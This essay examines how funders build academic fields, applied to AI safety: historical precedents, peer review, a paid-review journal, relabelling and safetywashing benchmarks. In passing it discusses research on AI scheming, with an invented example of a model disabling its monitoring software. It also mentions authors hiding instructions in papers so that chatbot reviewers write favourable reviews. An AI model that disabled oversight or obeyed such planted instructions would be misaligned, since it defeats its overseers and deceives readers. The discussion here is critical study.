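Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philanthropists paid for centres where philosophers and theologians could work on them full time. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the people at these centres were the obvious experts to ask. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course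 in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics.

Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million of early funding played a major part in the growth of bioethics. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though he admits this is hard to know. The scandals and new technology would have created demand for advice anyway, so the funding may mainly have determined who gave it. The parallel with alignment is fairly close, except that AI companies hired their own safety researchers, while the American medical profession left the field empty.

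A funder can turn a respected minority interest into a standard part of a discipline, as happened with law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The legal scholar Henry Manne later raised money to teach economics to law professors and federal judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended a seminar by 1990. Manne also arranged fellowships for economists to take law degrees. Of 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools, compared with four professors among the 21 former CHAI students.

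The Olin Foundation, a conservative American funder, began paying for law and economics programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. After Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and at least seven more American schools started Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989, or more than $9 million in 2017 dollars.

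This is much less than funders spend on AI safety in a year, and it helped make the subject permanent. But the Olin Foundation began funding it after scholars had spent decades developing ideas that other lawyers found useful. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A funder can't count on finding another discipline with so many easy discoveries left to make. Law schools also compete for prestige in a small national market, which made them likely to copy each other.

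Two attempts to establish new fields went badly: cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. In Muehlhauser's account, early advocates of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in the nearest established fields, who then shut them out. When the US government set up a national nanotechnology programme in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created molecular nanotechnology. Muehlhauser is unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have failed because their central claims were doubtful.

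Alignment ran some of the same risks. Its early advocates worked outside universities and published much of their writing on the forum LessWrong. Transformer reports that Krueger warned forum readers that some established academics thought them very confident about things they knew little about. A professor who publishes in the usual academic venues and treats colleagues' work with respect can prevent this kind of feud. If early grants to people such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley did so, they had a benefit that a count of papers wouldn't show, though it is hard to test whether a feud would have happened without them.

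The case studies somewhat overstate a funder's chances of success. Muehlhauser looked for candidates partly in collections of philanthropic success stories and chose cases with good sources. Historians are less likely to have written about a foundation that spent $5 million on a new subject and failed to establish it. His case study of environmentalism shows that large funders may matter little when public feeling changes. The share of Americans who named pollution as a problem that deserved more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations gave many of the new environmental organisations early money, but the movement grew mainly through ordinary supporters.

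### The price of changing subject

Besides founding a centre, funders can give a subject standing by paying respected researchers to take it up. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, estimated what this costs in medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic and invites scientists to apply. Myers measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, and compared how much that similarity and the money on offer affected whether the scientist applied.

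Similarity mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, so most applicants were already working on nearly the same thing. Larger budgets attracted more applications, but not many more.

An early abstract of *The Elasticity of Science*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a "qualitatively small difference", required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract (Myers, 2020) drops the figure and says that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money. It adds that targeted grants may still be worth the cost, because they seem to attract more productive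 scientists.

The Alignment Project looks cheap compared with these prices. Applicants had about a 7.5% chance of winning a grant, and the average grant was £450,000, so the expected value of applying was only about £34,000. If changing subject cost academics anything like $1 million a year, very few newcomers should have applied.

One explanation is that many applicants were already working on alignment or something close to it, which would mean the project created little new interest. Another is that the project let people keep their methods. Bergemann and Morris can apply their existing economics to a new problem, whereas a biologist who switches to a different disease may need new equipment and years of background knowledge. A theorist, or someone who runs experiments on language models, can probably change topic more easily than most NIH applicants. This would make the project an unusually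 cheap way to spread the subject, but only among people whose methods fit.

ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports in a summary of the early version of Myers's work that many scientists went back to their main interests when the targeted award ended. If alignment grantees do the same, a funder that wants lasting legitimacy should prefer permanent posts, or people early in their careers who don't yet have an established subject to go back to.

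### Workshops and socials

A conference event is a much cheaper way to introduce established researchers to safety. CAIS modeled two events held at NeurIPS, an evening social and a workshop where researchers submitted papers and competed for prizes. Its model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

| | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
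| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The workshop appears to be 94 times as cost-effective as the PhD. Most of its budget went to prizes, including some for authors who added an existential risk analysis to their papers. CAIS estimated that cutting $75,000 from the prizes would roughly double the return, to 7,000 QARYs per $1 million.

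These estimates depend on a tiny change in what people work on, which the model assumes will last for many years. Nobody measured that change, and the figures for it started as practitioners' guesses. For the social, CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee. One commenter checked the code and found that the model's estimate was about half a QARY per attendee, which is surprisingly high for a single social event.

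The model also favors the events over the PhD, because it counts attendees' research for years afterwards but leaves out the student's later career. It weights professors so heavily that a slight change in a few professors' plans becomes a very large benefit. People who choose to attend a safety event are presumably already curious about safety, so some of their later safety research would have happened without it.

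The workshop still looks reasonable if only a twentieth of the assumed effect is real, since it would yield about 165 QARYs per $1 million, almost the same as hiring the scientist. Running one at each of the three leading machine learning conferences would cost about $330,000 a year, which is less than a single American PhD may cost.

There are only a few such conferences, so a funder with $50 million can't spend much of it this way. A workshop also needs established researchers to propose it, speak at it and review the papers, and some of them work in groups that earlier grants supported. Somebody who leaves a workshop wanting to study alignment still needs a supervisor. Workshops therefore can't replace a university group, though they seem a better use of the first few hundred thousand dollars than another PhD place.

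Organisers could find out fairly cheaply whether the events work. When a social is oversubscribed, they could allocate places by lottery and, two years later, compare what the winners and losers have published. A few hundred names from one conference would probably be too few to detect the tiny change CAIS assumes, but several years of lotteries could at least show whether the effect is much larger than that.

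## What does peer review add, and does a field need professors to get it?

Peer review helps researchers by finding errors before they build on a result. It also helps outsiders who can't judge the work themselves by showing that independent experts thought a paper was sound enough to publish. Review can provide one benefit without the other. A good objection may improve a paper that a conference still rejects, and a hurried reviewer may accept a paper without checking its proofs.

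A minister or a judge mostly needs the certificate that peer review provides, while a company's safety team that wants to rely on a new way of monitoring models mostly needs someone to find the mistakes. The company may have better experts on its own staff than a conference could supply.

Researchers don't need a professor for either, since anyone can submit to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR and reviewers normally don't see the authors' names. A reader who objected to Transformer's article on insularity wrote that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, but gave no figures.

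Professors mainly bring experience with peer review. They know which earlier papers a reviewer will expect to see cited and which comparisons a result needs, and a first-time author without that help may lose months to avoidable rejections. They also have a career reason to finish papers, and their groups supply many of the reviewers. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid.

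Professors can also publish results that a company would rather withhold. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the findings would look. Conference reviewers can't correct for this, because they only see the papers the company releases. A professor doesn't need the company's permission to publish, at least for experiments on models that outsiders can use.

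### How reliable is conference review?

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 the organisers gave about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23%.

Those figures make review look more consistent than it was, because both committees rejected most papers and could easily agree about the weak ones. In each experiment, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on about 38% of all papers and reject three-quarters of each other's choices. The real committees did clearly better than chance, but an author whose paper was rejected has good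 reason to submit it elsewhere.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later counted the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores didn't predict citations among the accepted papers, though they did among the rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best. An outsider can therefore take acceptance as a sign that a paper probably isn't terrible, but not that it is better than many of the papers the conference rejected.

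None of this measures how many errors reviewers find. The best-known evidence on that comes from a trial at the British Medical Journal, in which researchers planted nine major mistakes in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine. Three such reviewers would together find between five and six if each caught mistakes at random, but presumably they tend to notice the same obvious ones. Machine learning reviewers may do better or worse, since they often have the code but rarely have time to run it.

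#### Overload and AI-written reviews

Both experiments took place before the overload was at its worst. The 2026 conference of AAAI, another large AI meeting, received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Verma reports that its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people, which must have included many with little experience of reviewing for the conference.

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what authors, reviewers and readers each stand to gain. In the model, when submissions rise, editors have to use less qualified reviewers or give the good ones more work, so decisions become less accurate. Mediocre papers then have a better chance of being accepted, which leads their authors to submit more. Journals that don't pay reviewers can't attract more of them by raising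 wages, as an ordinary employer would.

Some reviewers now cope by having a chatbot write their reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software and so has an interest in the answer, later estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. ICML has condemned the practice and, Transformer reports, has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a chatbot to write a favourable review.

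An AI-written review can still help the author, because a good model can find a mistake in a derivation that a tired student would miss. It does more damage to the value of acceptance as evidence of a paper's quality. Outsiders trust acceptance because they think several independent experts read the paper, and that isn't true if the reviewers all pasted it into the same model.

Conferences assign all their reviewers at once, which makes a safety paper more likely to go to someone who knows little about alignment. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave simultaneous assignment as a reason for abandoning its single yearly deadline in October. Under the old system, it assigned reviewers by availability, not necessarily by expertise. Editors will now choose reviewers for each paper as it arrives. If this works, it will improve review in reinforcement learning at no cost to safety funders.

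### Is review too slow to matter?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write.

The usual reply is that colleagues don't have to wait for review because they can read the preprint, which researchers post online beforehand. Adam Gleave said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Preprints avoid the delay, but Hilton's point still applies because someone has to write the paper.

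Peer review adds most to claims that people will still rely on after a year, such as a proof or a general method, and least to a test of a model that its developer will soon replace. An objection that comes too late for a company already using a method is still valuable to a student about to spend two years extending it, or to a regulator drafting a rule that will last for a decade.

Online forums offer faster criticism. A former neuroscientist, commenting on a post by the Montreal professor David Krueger, argued that public comments produce far more analysis in the same time than a private exchange with reviewers. That is plausible for a widely read post, but readers choose what to comment on, so a technical result by someone unknown may get no serious reading. A conference assigns someone to read every paper it sends out for review.

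### Why researchers outside universities don't publish

Krueger's post *Publish or perish* (2023) gives three reasons that safety researchers outside universities offered for not submitting to academic venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to; they don't know how to write machine learning papers; and they are too busy, and nobody wants to do it. Krueger calls this a stylised account of a few conversations, so it can't show how common each reason is.

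Krueger thought the last reason was really about incentives, and that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders can read. He also suggested, admitting that it was cynical, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to go through them and more skilled people don't get the chance to find the flaws. One commenter thought it much more likely that people exaggerate the drawbacks of publishing because formatting papers and answering reviewers are dull.

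A grant to a professor removes two of the three obstacles, because the professor knows how to write papers and the students need to publish them. But a funder could remove both in less than five years by paying for a technical editor at a nonprofit, or by making a preprint a condition of the grant.

A better reason some researchers have for not publishing is the time it takes. A commenter who works on alignment and neuroscience guessed that, for some projects, aiming at a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for research and for explaining it to other specialists. The loss would be greater if aiming at a conference also changed what people chose to study. This commenter had reached many neuroscientists by contacting them directly, and doubted that journal articles would have reached as many. Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that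 most people aren't nearly so active in seeking out experts. Reviewers would also quickly point out that some forum work repeats research its author hasn't heard of.

According to Transformer, language researchers have made the same complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, who they say tend to rediscover existing methods. A reviewer from the older field can prevent this by naming the earlier paper. That takes less effort than most of what peer review provides, but it requires reviewers from outside the author's circle.

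Much of the benefit of peer review may come before anyone reviews the paper, from having to write it clearly. In a comment on *Publish or perish*, someone working in mainstream machine learning called conference reviewing "atrocious", but found research on LessWrong even harder to understand than academic papers, and recommended posting preprints instead. Another commenter had shown forum posts to machine learning researchers. Some couldn't tell what the posts were claiming, and others had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. A clearly written preprint would have made the claims understandable, but only some form of certification would have reassured the researchers who didn't know the author.

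This picture may be somewhat out of date. A later comment on Krueger's post noted that the field had moved significantly towards academic publishing within two years, and a reader of Transformer made a similar point about the field's insularity in general. The reader who said that most MATS participants publish added that the rest do research that academics don't find interesting. If so, writing better papers wouldn't help them much.

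### What an outsider noticed about scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, is a good example of what outside scrutiny can catch. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language.

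In one of the ape researchers' striking stories, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Nobody could tell from one incident whether Washoe had invented a name for swans or had pointed out some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, at Columbia University, at first believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was making sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often copying signs the teacher had just made, and he published this in 1979.

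Summerfield and colleagues argued that scheming research risked similar mistakes because it relied too much on anecdotes, described models in terms suited to human minds, and lacked a clear theory of what scheming is. They also wanted more control conditions. As an invented example, suppose a model disables its monitoring software in 12 of 100 trials when the software gets in the way of its task. Those trials alone would suggest strategy, but if the model also disables the software in 11 of 100 trials when it isn't in the way, the cause is probably carelessness with files.

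Summerfield and colleagues were worried about the researchers as well as the experiments. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they wrote that a small, overlapping set of authors had produced most of the papers. They thought these authors might read too much into ambiguous behaviour because they belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. The journalist Sigal Samuel stressed in Vox that Summerfield and colleagues wanted more rigour because they took the risk seriously.

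Readers of Transformer disagreed about the wider charge that the field is insular. One replied that safety research now happens in companies, government institutes, start-ups, nonprofits and universities, and doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. Another, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed that the field spends too little time checking its assumptions. Neither addressed whether the scheming experiments had proper controls.

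The experiments do have a reasonable defence. One well-documented case may be enough to show that a model can deceive its developers. Controls matter when researchers want to explain why a model did something or predict how often it will do so again. The comparison with apes is also a little unfair, because other researchers with access to the model can rerun an AI experiment thousands of times, whereas nobody could raise Nim again. But headlines about scheming are usually about motives, and the criticism seems right for claims of that kind.

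Peer review didn't produce this criticism. Summerfield and colleagues posted it as a preprint from a government institute, and a typical NeurIPS reviewer wouldn't have known the history of ape research. It helped that Summerfield had learned psychology in an academic career outside AI safety. A funder who wants more criticism like this could pay psychologists or statisticians to examine important safety papers, without first persuading them to set up a safety group.

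### Paying for reviews directly

A new publication, the Alignment Journal, is testing whether philanthropists can buy peer review in this way. It pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, and publishes a summary by a reviewer with every accepted paper. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

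The organisers first tested payments and summaries on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. They then proposed a more generous scheme for the journal, which they expect to adjust as they learn.

| | Conference trial | Journal's initial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the usual rate |
| Early report | No bonus | $100 for each week before the deadline |
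| Writing the summary | $100 | $300 |
| Total per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

Under the proposal, someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, and then the summary, would earn $1,500.

In the trial, the first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies after the conference. This might mean the journal should pay for the whole exchange, or only that the conference deadline had kept reviewers on schedule. The organisers described the trial before sending out the payments or surveying participants, and they had no unpaid group for comparison. The trial therefore shows that such a scheme can run, but not that paying reviewers makes reviews better.

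The summaries look more promising. One reviewer wrote that a paper's main result was a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known work. Another pointed out that a paper modelling how general abilities appear in larger AI systems never explained why they appear so suddenly. An outsider learns far more from comments like these than from the word "accepted". The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the wording, but there were few. The journal lets authors withdraw a paper if they can't accept its summary, so the harshest summaries may never appear.

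#### Objections to payment

The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's Wrong with Paying for Peer Review?* (2021) argued that paying even $100 per review would wipe out the surplus of most publishers run by academic societies. It also warned of conflicts of interest at journals funded by fees from accepted papers. Such a journal would have to pay for reviews of papers it rejects but earn nothing from them, which gives it a reason to reject fewer. The Alignment Journal plans to charge authors nothing, so it avoids this conflict but depends on donors.

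Editors might also send paid work to their friends, and the organisers acknowledge that academics elsewhere might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including most staff of government bodies such as AISI and students on American education visas. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, but admits this is a weaker incentive.

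Pagliaro, Della Pina and Ciriminna (2026) think that overloaded journals must pay reviewers, and report that some have started to, including by paying statisticians to verify a paper's methods. Paying a specialist for one defined check seems easier to get right than paying for a general opinion. It would also suit the scheming experiments, where the main question was whether the controls supported the conclusion.

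Cost is a smaller obstacle for safety funders than for academic societies. The organisers estimate that an American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so $3,000 of reviewing would raise that cost by 1.5% to 6%. At $3,000 each, reviewing the 954 safety papers that the three main conferences accepted in 2026 would cost about $2.9 million. If the conferences accepted one safety submission in four, reviewing the rejected papers as well would bring the total to about $11.4 million, roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

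Finding the reviewers would be harder. At the trial's average of 2.5 reviews per paper, those submissions would need about 9,500 reviews, or 16 a year from each of the roughly 600 people who work full time on technical safety. Conferences find enough reviewers only because they draw on thousands of people from the rest of machine learning.

#### The journal's first weeks

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit. At about that time, the journal's website listed four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two papers had none. This shows that offering to pay reviewers doesn't produce them at once, but it isn't a sign of failure, because the journal had only just opened. The organisers hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission.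 They require authors to post a preprint first, so people can read the work without waiting for review.

Even if the journal succeeds, it will cover only part of safety research. Its editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, such as theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments. They will reject without review benchmark papers, capability tests that offer no conceptual advance, and interpretability papers that only report what someone found inside a model. They do welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in advanced systems and refutations of published results, but the organisers said before the launch that they had no plans yet for replications of experiments. Much of what university groups, companies and MATS participants produce will still have to go to the conferences.

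The journal also relies on professors, although it doesn't fund their groups. At least four of its eight senior editors hold university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. Others, including Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, come from nonprofits. Murfet left a permanent post at the University of Melbourne to join Timaeus. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the MIT editor, is a former CHAI student, and the advisory board includes Scott Aaronson, who has received Open Philanthropy support for his safety work at UT Austin. Earlier academic funding helped supply people whose reputations might persuade a sceptical mathematician to submit. But those people are already available, and the journal didn't need another PhD grant to recruit them.

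### How much of this depends on funding professors?

A grant that funds a PhD student also pays indirectly for peer review, and the trial's prices give a rough idea of what that reviewing is worth. Suppose the student reviews 12 papers a year. At the trial's average of $300 per review, that is $3,600 of work, or about 7% of the $50,000 that the Center for AI Safety's model allows for a year of a PhD. If only a third of those papers are about safety, the useful share falls to a little over 2%. It would be nearer 10% at the journal's planned rates, but those rates are for unusually careful reviews. Either way, reviewing adds only a little to the grant's value, so the funder has to justify the grant on other grounds.

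A field needs professors more for certification than for finding errors, because outsiders want to hear from people who have nothing to gain from the answer. Staff at a safety nonprofit depend on safety funders, and staff at a company depend on the company, but a professor with tenure and a university salary can say that a famous result is wrong without losing their job. A large grant weakens this advantage, because a professor whose students are all paid by one funder has a reason not to upset that funder. The most credible reviewers may be professors who know enough about safety to judge the work and take little or no money from the field's main donors.

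A funder can therefore get most of the return from peer review without making new grants to professors' groups. A five-year PhD costs $250,000 in the Center for AI Safety's model. At the journal's planned rate, the same money could buy careful reviews of about 80 papers within months. Professors would probably write many of those reviews, and universities already pay their salaries.

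## Do funded professors work on the funder's problem or relabel their own?

Funding a professor can strengthen AI safety by training students and adding prestige only if the professor's group really works on safety. Relabelling means presenting work one would have done anyway as safety research to win a grant, and it takes little effort. For example, a professor who studies why image classifiers fail on blurry photographs can truthfully call the project robustness research, which is also a safety subject. Medical scientists mostly applied for targeted money when the topic was already close to their own, so safety funders should expect a good deal of relabelling.

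A professor who sincerely switches to the funder's problem still has to publish. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an online essay in favour of moving the field into universities, one critic argued that the need to publish pushes academics towards work they can do with current systems and subproblems they can solve quickly. Research on how to control a system far more capable than its makers may produce nothing publishable for years, which is longer than a PhD student can wait.

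If the critic is right, the harm goes well beyond a few irrelevant papers. Students learn from their supervisor what a good safety problem looks like, and they take that view into safety jobs and later into their own groups. Colleagues may come to respect only the diluted version of the subject, and a department may fill its new safety post with someone who works on the old topic. The better academic safety funding is at training people and winning respect, the more it would entrench the wrong problem.

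The essay's author replied that academia requires well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and that solving slightly wrong problems would still improve a field that can't measure its progress. That is reasonable if the problems are only slightly wrong. A relabelled grant may also pay for one more student, who learns to do research and might later take a safety role. But a grant for work on the funder's own problem could have produced the same training and a relevant thesis.

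### How much is adjacent research worth?

The objection assumes that professors' ordinary work does little for safety. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that it does quite a lot. Leech compared the few people working explicitly on aligning very advanced AI with the many academics in neighbouring subjects, such as robustness and transparency, who often had no interest in advanced AI.

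Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and calculated the share whose work was relevant like this:

*relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)*

C is the share of AI research that improves capabilities, and S is the share on the safety of present systems. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps make present systems safe. SL is the share of research on present systems that will carry over to much more advanced ones. Leech then assumed that adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than explicit alignment work, and still found that the two groups could contribute similar amounts.

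Academics could still contribute a lot after a discount that heavy because there are so many of them. As a rough calculation, if there were 100 dedicated researchers, close to the 110 or so that Leech found in a review of safety work from 2019, and 90,000 academics, then at an 80% discount it would take 500 relevant academics, or 0.6% of the total, to match the dedicated group. But nobody knows the discount. One commenter thought that not knowing about the danger from advanced AI might make someone's work on a relevant topic 10% less useful, or 98% less. At 98%, it would take 5,000, or 5.6% of the total.

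The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 1% of academics were relevant, that guess would imply a discount of about 95%. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and Shlegeris named two by dedicated researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more significant to him. Leech said the nine were only examples that came to mind. Shlegeris still gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right.

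Leech called the estimate conservative because it left out some of academia's main strengths, including experienced supervisors and influence over hundreds of students. Shlegeris doubted that this omission mattered much. It seemed to him that most university safety researchers had supervisors without very good ideas about long-term alignment. That fits Adam Gleave's view that a PhD does little to teach students which results would matter for safety.

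#### What has happened since

Leech predicted that universities would do much more safety research, and the sharp rise in safety papers at AI conferences suggests that they have. Academia did get involved, although one commenter had thought it plausible that it never would. Leech also seems to have been right to assume that work on current systems would stay relevant. The most capable systems of 2026 are still language models, which university groups could already study in 2020, whereas some critics of academic research had expected advanced AI to look quite different.

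The growing number of safety papers does not help settle the disagreement about value, because relabelling would also increase the count. In a later review of the post, Leech judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound" and asked for any measure of real progress to replace the headcount.

Counting papers by subject can mislead a funder when two groups use the same word for different problems, as they do with interpretability. One participant in the debate about academia cited SHAP and LIME, two popular methods from universities, as proof that academics had led the field. These methods estimate which inputs influenced a model's answer, while safety researchers mostly want to know what the model did with those inputs. A commenter on Leech's post, who was testing AI models in hospitals, believed that at least 90% of explainability research had very little value for that purpose.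 A funder who searches for "interpretability" will find both kinds of work, even if nobody is being dishonest.

Leech's argument also gives funders only a weak reason to support adjacent work, because universities and public agencies already pay for that work if it is valuable. A safety grant that only renames it adds nothing. The gain comes from turning an adjacent researcher into a dedicated one. If adjacent work is discounted by 80%, the change makes each hour of the researcher's work five times as valuable, and at 98% it makes each hour fifty times as valuable. The more heavily someone discounts adjacent work, the more they gain from a grant that changes a professor's subject, and the more reason they have to check that the subject changed.

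### A million dollars for a coding benchmark

Sometimes the professor does what the funder asked, and the dispute is about whether the funder chose a safety problem. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI agents do software engineering. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Assistant professor Karthik Narasimhan led the project. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the award to May 2024.

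Two months later, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) objected that at least two grants from the same programme had gone to professors who were developing agents themselves, and so advancing capabilities. The other was $547,452 to Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon, who had co-founded a company that builds AI software developers.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, had deliberately asked for capability measurement. It wrote in its call for proposals that experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform human professionals, and that existing tests were too easy to settle this. It wanted tests on which a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure people who feared imminent catastrophe. Proposals to build better agents were ineligible, as were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or have good values. Its examples of ineligible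 work included ReAct, an agent design that Narasimhan had co-authored.

This makes the Princeton grant a poor example of relabelling, since the group had no need to disguise a capability benchmark as anything else. The group might still have made a smaller benchmark without the money, because a group that builds agents needs good tests of them.

Open Philanthropy accepted that better tests could speed up dangerous AI, because developers improve what they can measure. Before launching the programme, it asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether it was a good idea. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, and one leaned negative. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, but it tried to include several schools of thought.

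The programme made $25 million in grants, and some of its other benchmarks soon proved useful. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used two of them, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for cybersecurity, to test new models before release. Cybench was probably funded by the $2,937,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for Percy Liang's group at Stanford. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also said that tests of cyberattack skills were better than tests of general coding ability. Princeton's project would have been a weaker candidate by that standard, although the call also listed the automation of AI research as a danger, and software engineering is a large part of AI research.

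The grant looks weaker as a way to train safety researchers. Students who spend two years testing coding agents learn how to build them, which is what AI companies hire people to do. One commenter on defun's post thought the two grants were almost certainly worth the money if they led ten new people to work on safety within a year, and probably not if they led only one. Nobody seems to have counted how many people the grants led to work on safety.

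### Can a funder tell safety from capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. They define safetywashing as passing off capability progress as safety progress. One of the three causes they give is that researchers want to appeal to grantmakers, and another is that people assume anything from a famous safety researcher must be safety research. Dan Hendrycks and several of his coauthors on the paper work at the Center for AI Safety.

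They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted average of the 12 scores that best separated the models. This average served as each model's capability score and captured about 71% of the variation between models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer behaviour, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

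| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long, difficult texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
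| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

*Safetywashing* found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general capability. A professor who wants to improve question answering could present the work as truthfulness research and report a higher TruthfulQA score that a larger model would have achieved anyway. A funder can't rule this out from the research topic alone, because benchmarks on the same topic can differ. The Center for AI Safety uses adversarial robustness as the standard for judging relevance when it estimates the value of research, yet ANLI, an older robustness test, has a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while jailbreak tests have weak negative correlations.

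Ren and colleagues go further and say that methods for supervising advanced AI tend to be repackaged capability research because they use benchmarks such as QuALITY. That doesn't follow from the correlations. Someone studying how a weak judge can supervise a stronger model needs difficult questions with known answers, and may not care which model scores highest. Comparing methods on a single model also removes most of the problem, because capability stays the same. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

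#### Newer tests

The problem persists with newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour each agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other measures of bias. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse too many harmless ones, did measure something distinct.

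On the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, more capable models did worse, so a professor can't improve the score just by using a bigger model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains some results of this kind: a more capable model can produce harmful material, such as a weapon design, that an older one couldn't. Problems that get worse as AI improves are probably among the best subjects for a safety grant.

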